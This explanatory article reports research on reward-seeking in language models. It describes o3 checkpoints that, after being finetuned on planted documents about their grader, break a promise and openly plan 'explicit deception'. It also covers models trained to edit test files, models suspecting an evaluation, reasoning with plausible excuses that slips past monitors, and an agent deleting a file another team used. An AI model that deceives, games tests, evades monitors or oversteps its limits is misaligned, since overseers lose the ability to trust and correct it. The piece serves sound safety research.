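The main experiment used four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, from a capabilities-focused o3 training run with no safety training. Each checkpoint needed 36 finetuned copies, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. These copies then worked through 14 sets of coding tasks.

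On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gap between two authorities changed comparatively little when neither was the grader. If later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to any authority in the documents, those gaps should have grown too. The rise in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma.

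A further experiment tested honesty instead of style. The agent needed a restricted file-editing tool to finish a coding task, but the supervisor granted access only if the agent promised never to use it. One copy of each checkpoint learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, while the other copy learned the reverse.

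The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing rather than honesty multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late checkpoint and about 2 in the early one.

In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint noted that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if the model kept its commitment. It called its plan "explicit deception" and carried it out.

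The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to this 87% rate even before it had seen any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing did not make an honest model dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly honest, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task finished. The experiment showed that the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader.

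The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report. The finetuning documents had described similar conflicts between honesty and finishing a task, so both tests resembled those documents more closely than the style experiments did.

### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained versions of the open models gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both learned to edit the test files, which is reward hacking. A model could do this out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without aiming to satisfy graders in general.

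Højmark and colleagues applied their method to these models, which they had not trained themselves. When the models chose between comprehensions and loops on short Python tasks, the mean shift towards the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to cheat. In Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had internalised the training more.

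The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them can't explain why these models changed their programming style to suit the grader. This is the study's best evidence that training a model to please a grader in one way can lead it to do so in other ways. However, the large figure is for one style choice on one set of tasks, and Kimi's gaps on the promise task were smaller or negative.

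### Other explanations for the o3 result

Later checkpoints might simply remember the documents better. All four checkpoints recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly when asked directly, but the later ones mentioned the documents more often while working. In ten of the task sets, the share of the longest stretches of reasoning that mentioned the documents rose from about 1% to 11%.

Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model had correctly recalled a preference. The probability that the grader's gap had grown was still at least 99.7% for each opponent, compared with 60–89% for the pairs without a grader. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any of the ten sets, so the comparison uses a small and unusual sample. They also found the trend when they compared reasoning of equal length, used plain percentages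 instead of log-odds, and included garbled answers.

The models almost never mentioned any authority except the grader, which remains a difficulty for the test. The filter accepts an answer in which the model recalls the grader's preference and ignores the leadership's. That model is acting on a belief about its grader, but it isn't knowingly overruling its developers, whereas in the transcript about the promise it was. Thinking of the grader first is arguably already a sign of the tendency in question, but a large gap on quotation marks is still weaker evidence of disobedience than the same gap on honesty.

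The evidence on training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short tasks, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since o3. It doesn't show how much safety training would have reduced the effect. The original gpt-oss-120b, a released model, already showed some bias towards the grader. A gap of zero wouldn't establish that a new model is indifferent to the grader, because failing to implant the belief would produce the same result, and the researchers had to adjust their documents repeatedly before the method worked.

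### Models that recognise the test

Højmark and colleagues also tried putting the conflict in the prompt, which takes far fewer resources. Both the early and the late o3 checkpoint shifted towards the grader, so this method can detect reward-seeking, but it couldn't rank the two checkpoints. The early checkpoint had the larger gaps when the conflict appeared in the system or developer instructions, and the results were mixed when it appeared in the user's message.

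The likely reason is that a capable model considers why it would be told such a thing. When OpenAI's gpt-5.5 was given a preference of this kind, its reasoning included "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI". When the conflict was in the user's message, the model shifted towards the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points against the two other authorities. These shifts became −9 and −5 points after the researchers added a one-line label hinting at a hidden purpose.

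A model that shifts away from the stated grader can still be seeking reward. In another transcript, a model decided to side with users because it thought the real graders would reward this. Such a model would get a perfect score on a test of whether it serves users.

Implanted beliefs avoid this problem only if the model accepts them. Automated checks of about 80,000 answers, followed by a manual review of the most suspicious ones, found one answer in which a model suspected that the information about graders might be a distraction. The search could find only doubts that a model had put into words. One commenter on *measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the researchers' own summary, expects that training on fake documents may stop working as models get better at noticing false information, and adds that developers could probably already train models to spot it.

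### What training favours when graders miss things

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, an incentive analysis from December 2026, addresses what training selects for. It argues broadly that optimising for reward favours both violations that escape detection and reasoning that arrives at a convenient justification.

Suppose an honest attempt at a task passes the tests 60% of the time, for an average reward of 0.6. A crude shortcut always passes, but a monitor catches it 80% of the time and sets the reward to 0, so it earns 0.2 on average. A subtle shortcut also always passes but is caught only 10% of the time, so it earns 0.9. Training will make the crude shortcut rarer and the subtle one more common, so the developers may see fewer violations while the actual number grows.

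Suppose the monitor also reads the model's reasoning, and catches a shortcut 50% of the time when the reasoning is frank but 10% of the time when it contains a plausible excuse. The average rewards are then 0.5 and 0.9, so training favours the excuse as well as the shortcut. This calculation doesn't require the model to think about reward, so it can apply even if Turner is right about what trained models pursue.

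*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave coding agents a test that contradicted the written specification. Agents that broke the rules excused this by calling the tests "the source of truth" or treating the prohibition as meant for normal cases. The experiment doesn't show where they learned to reason like this.

### Cheating rates

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

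These rates show large differences in conduct, but not the motives behind it. Gray Swan counts both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free disk space deleted a large file another team was still using, which an agent might do out of carelessness. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, likewise classifies behaviour as cheating when a model leaves the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule, whatever the reason.

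Unclear instructions may be one reason models cheat. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, five of seven models cheated, in 88% of episodes overall. When the researchers added one sentence stating which requirement had priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes, and in all but one the agent left the contradictory test failing and reported the conflict. This suggests that the models had misjudged what people wanted. But a reward-seeking model might behave the same way if it took the sentence as information about how the grader would score it.

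Agents may also cheat because they imitate others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a cheat that had passed, 94% also cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, which makes little sense for an agent that cares only about acceptance. But nearly all copied a cheat labelled as accepted, so imitation and the prospect of acceptance probably both played a part.

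A low rate of cheating is also ambiguous. GPT-6.2 Astra may cheat rarely because it does what people intend, or because it has learned that graders look for cheating. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes.

### Compared with the ideal agent

Like AIXI, the late o3 checkpoint acts differently when its beliefs about the source of reward change. It can also put the grader's approval ahead of a promise and of its developers' known wishes. The argument about reward tampering starts from this kind of preference.

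But the preference is partial and depends on the setting. If nothing else affected its score, an agent that maximised only the grader's reward would write comprehensions every time the grader favoured them and never when it favoured loops, a gap of 100 percentage points on every set of tasks. The gpt-oss-120b model trained to cheat came fairly close on one set, while the original model had a gap of 33 and Kimi K2.5 hardly any. Højmark and colleagues report that steering Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 away from its internal representation of the grader lowered its reward in training. A commenter on the summary post quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing grader awareness had mainly superficial effects, such as changes in style and presentation.

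The experiments also provide little evidence about planning. AIXI adds up rewards over its whole future, so it would gain a great deal from securing its supply of reward. Some of the coding tasks gave the o3 checkpoints a chance to sabotage a shutdown script or write inflated rewards into a successor's training, but Højmark and colleagues scored only the style of the code on those tasks. Their results therefore don't show whether the checkpoints looked beyond the current task. A model that tries to pass only the current test is closer to an agent with a very short horizon, which has much less reason to take over the reward signal.

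Højmark and colleagues' measure can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding retraining. The two behave alike under supervision. If supervision ended, the first would have no approval left to pursue, and the second would have no further reason to please anyone.
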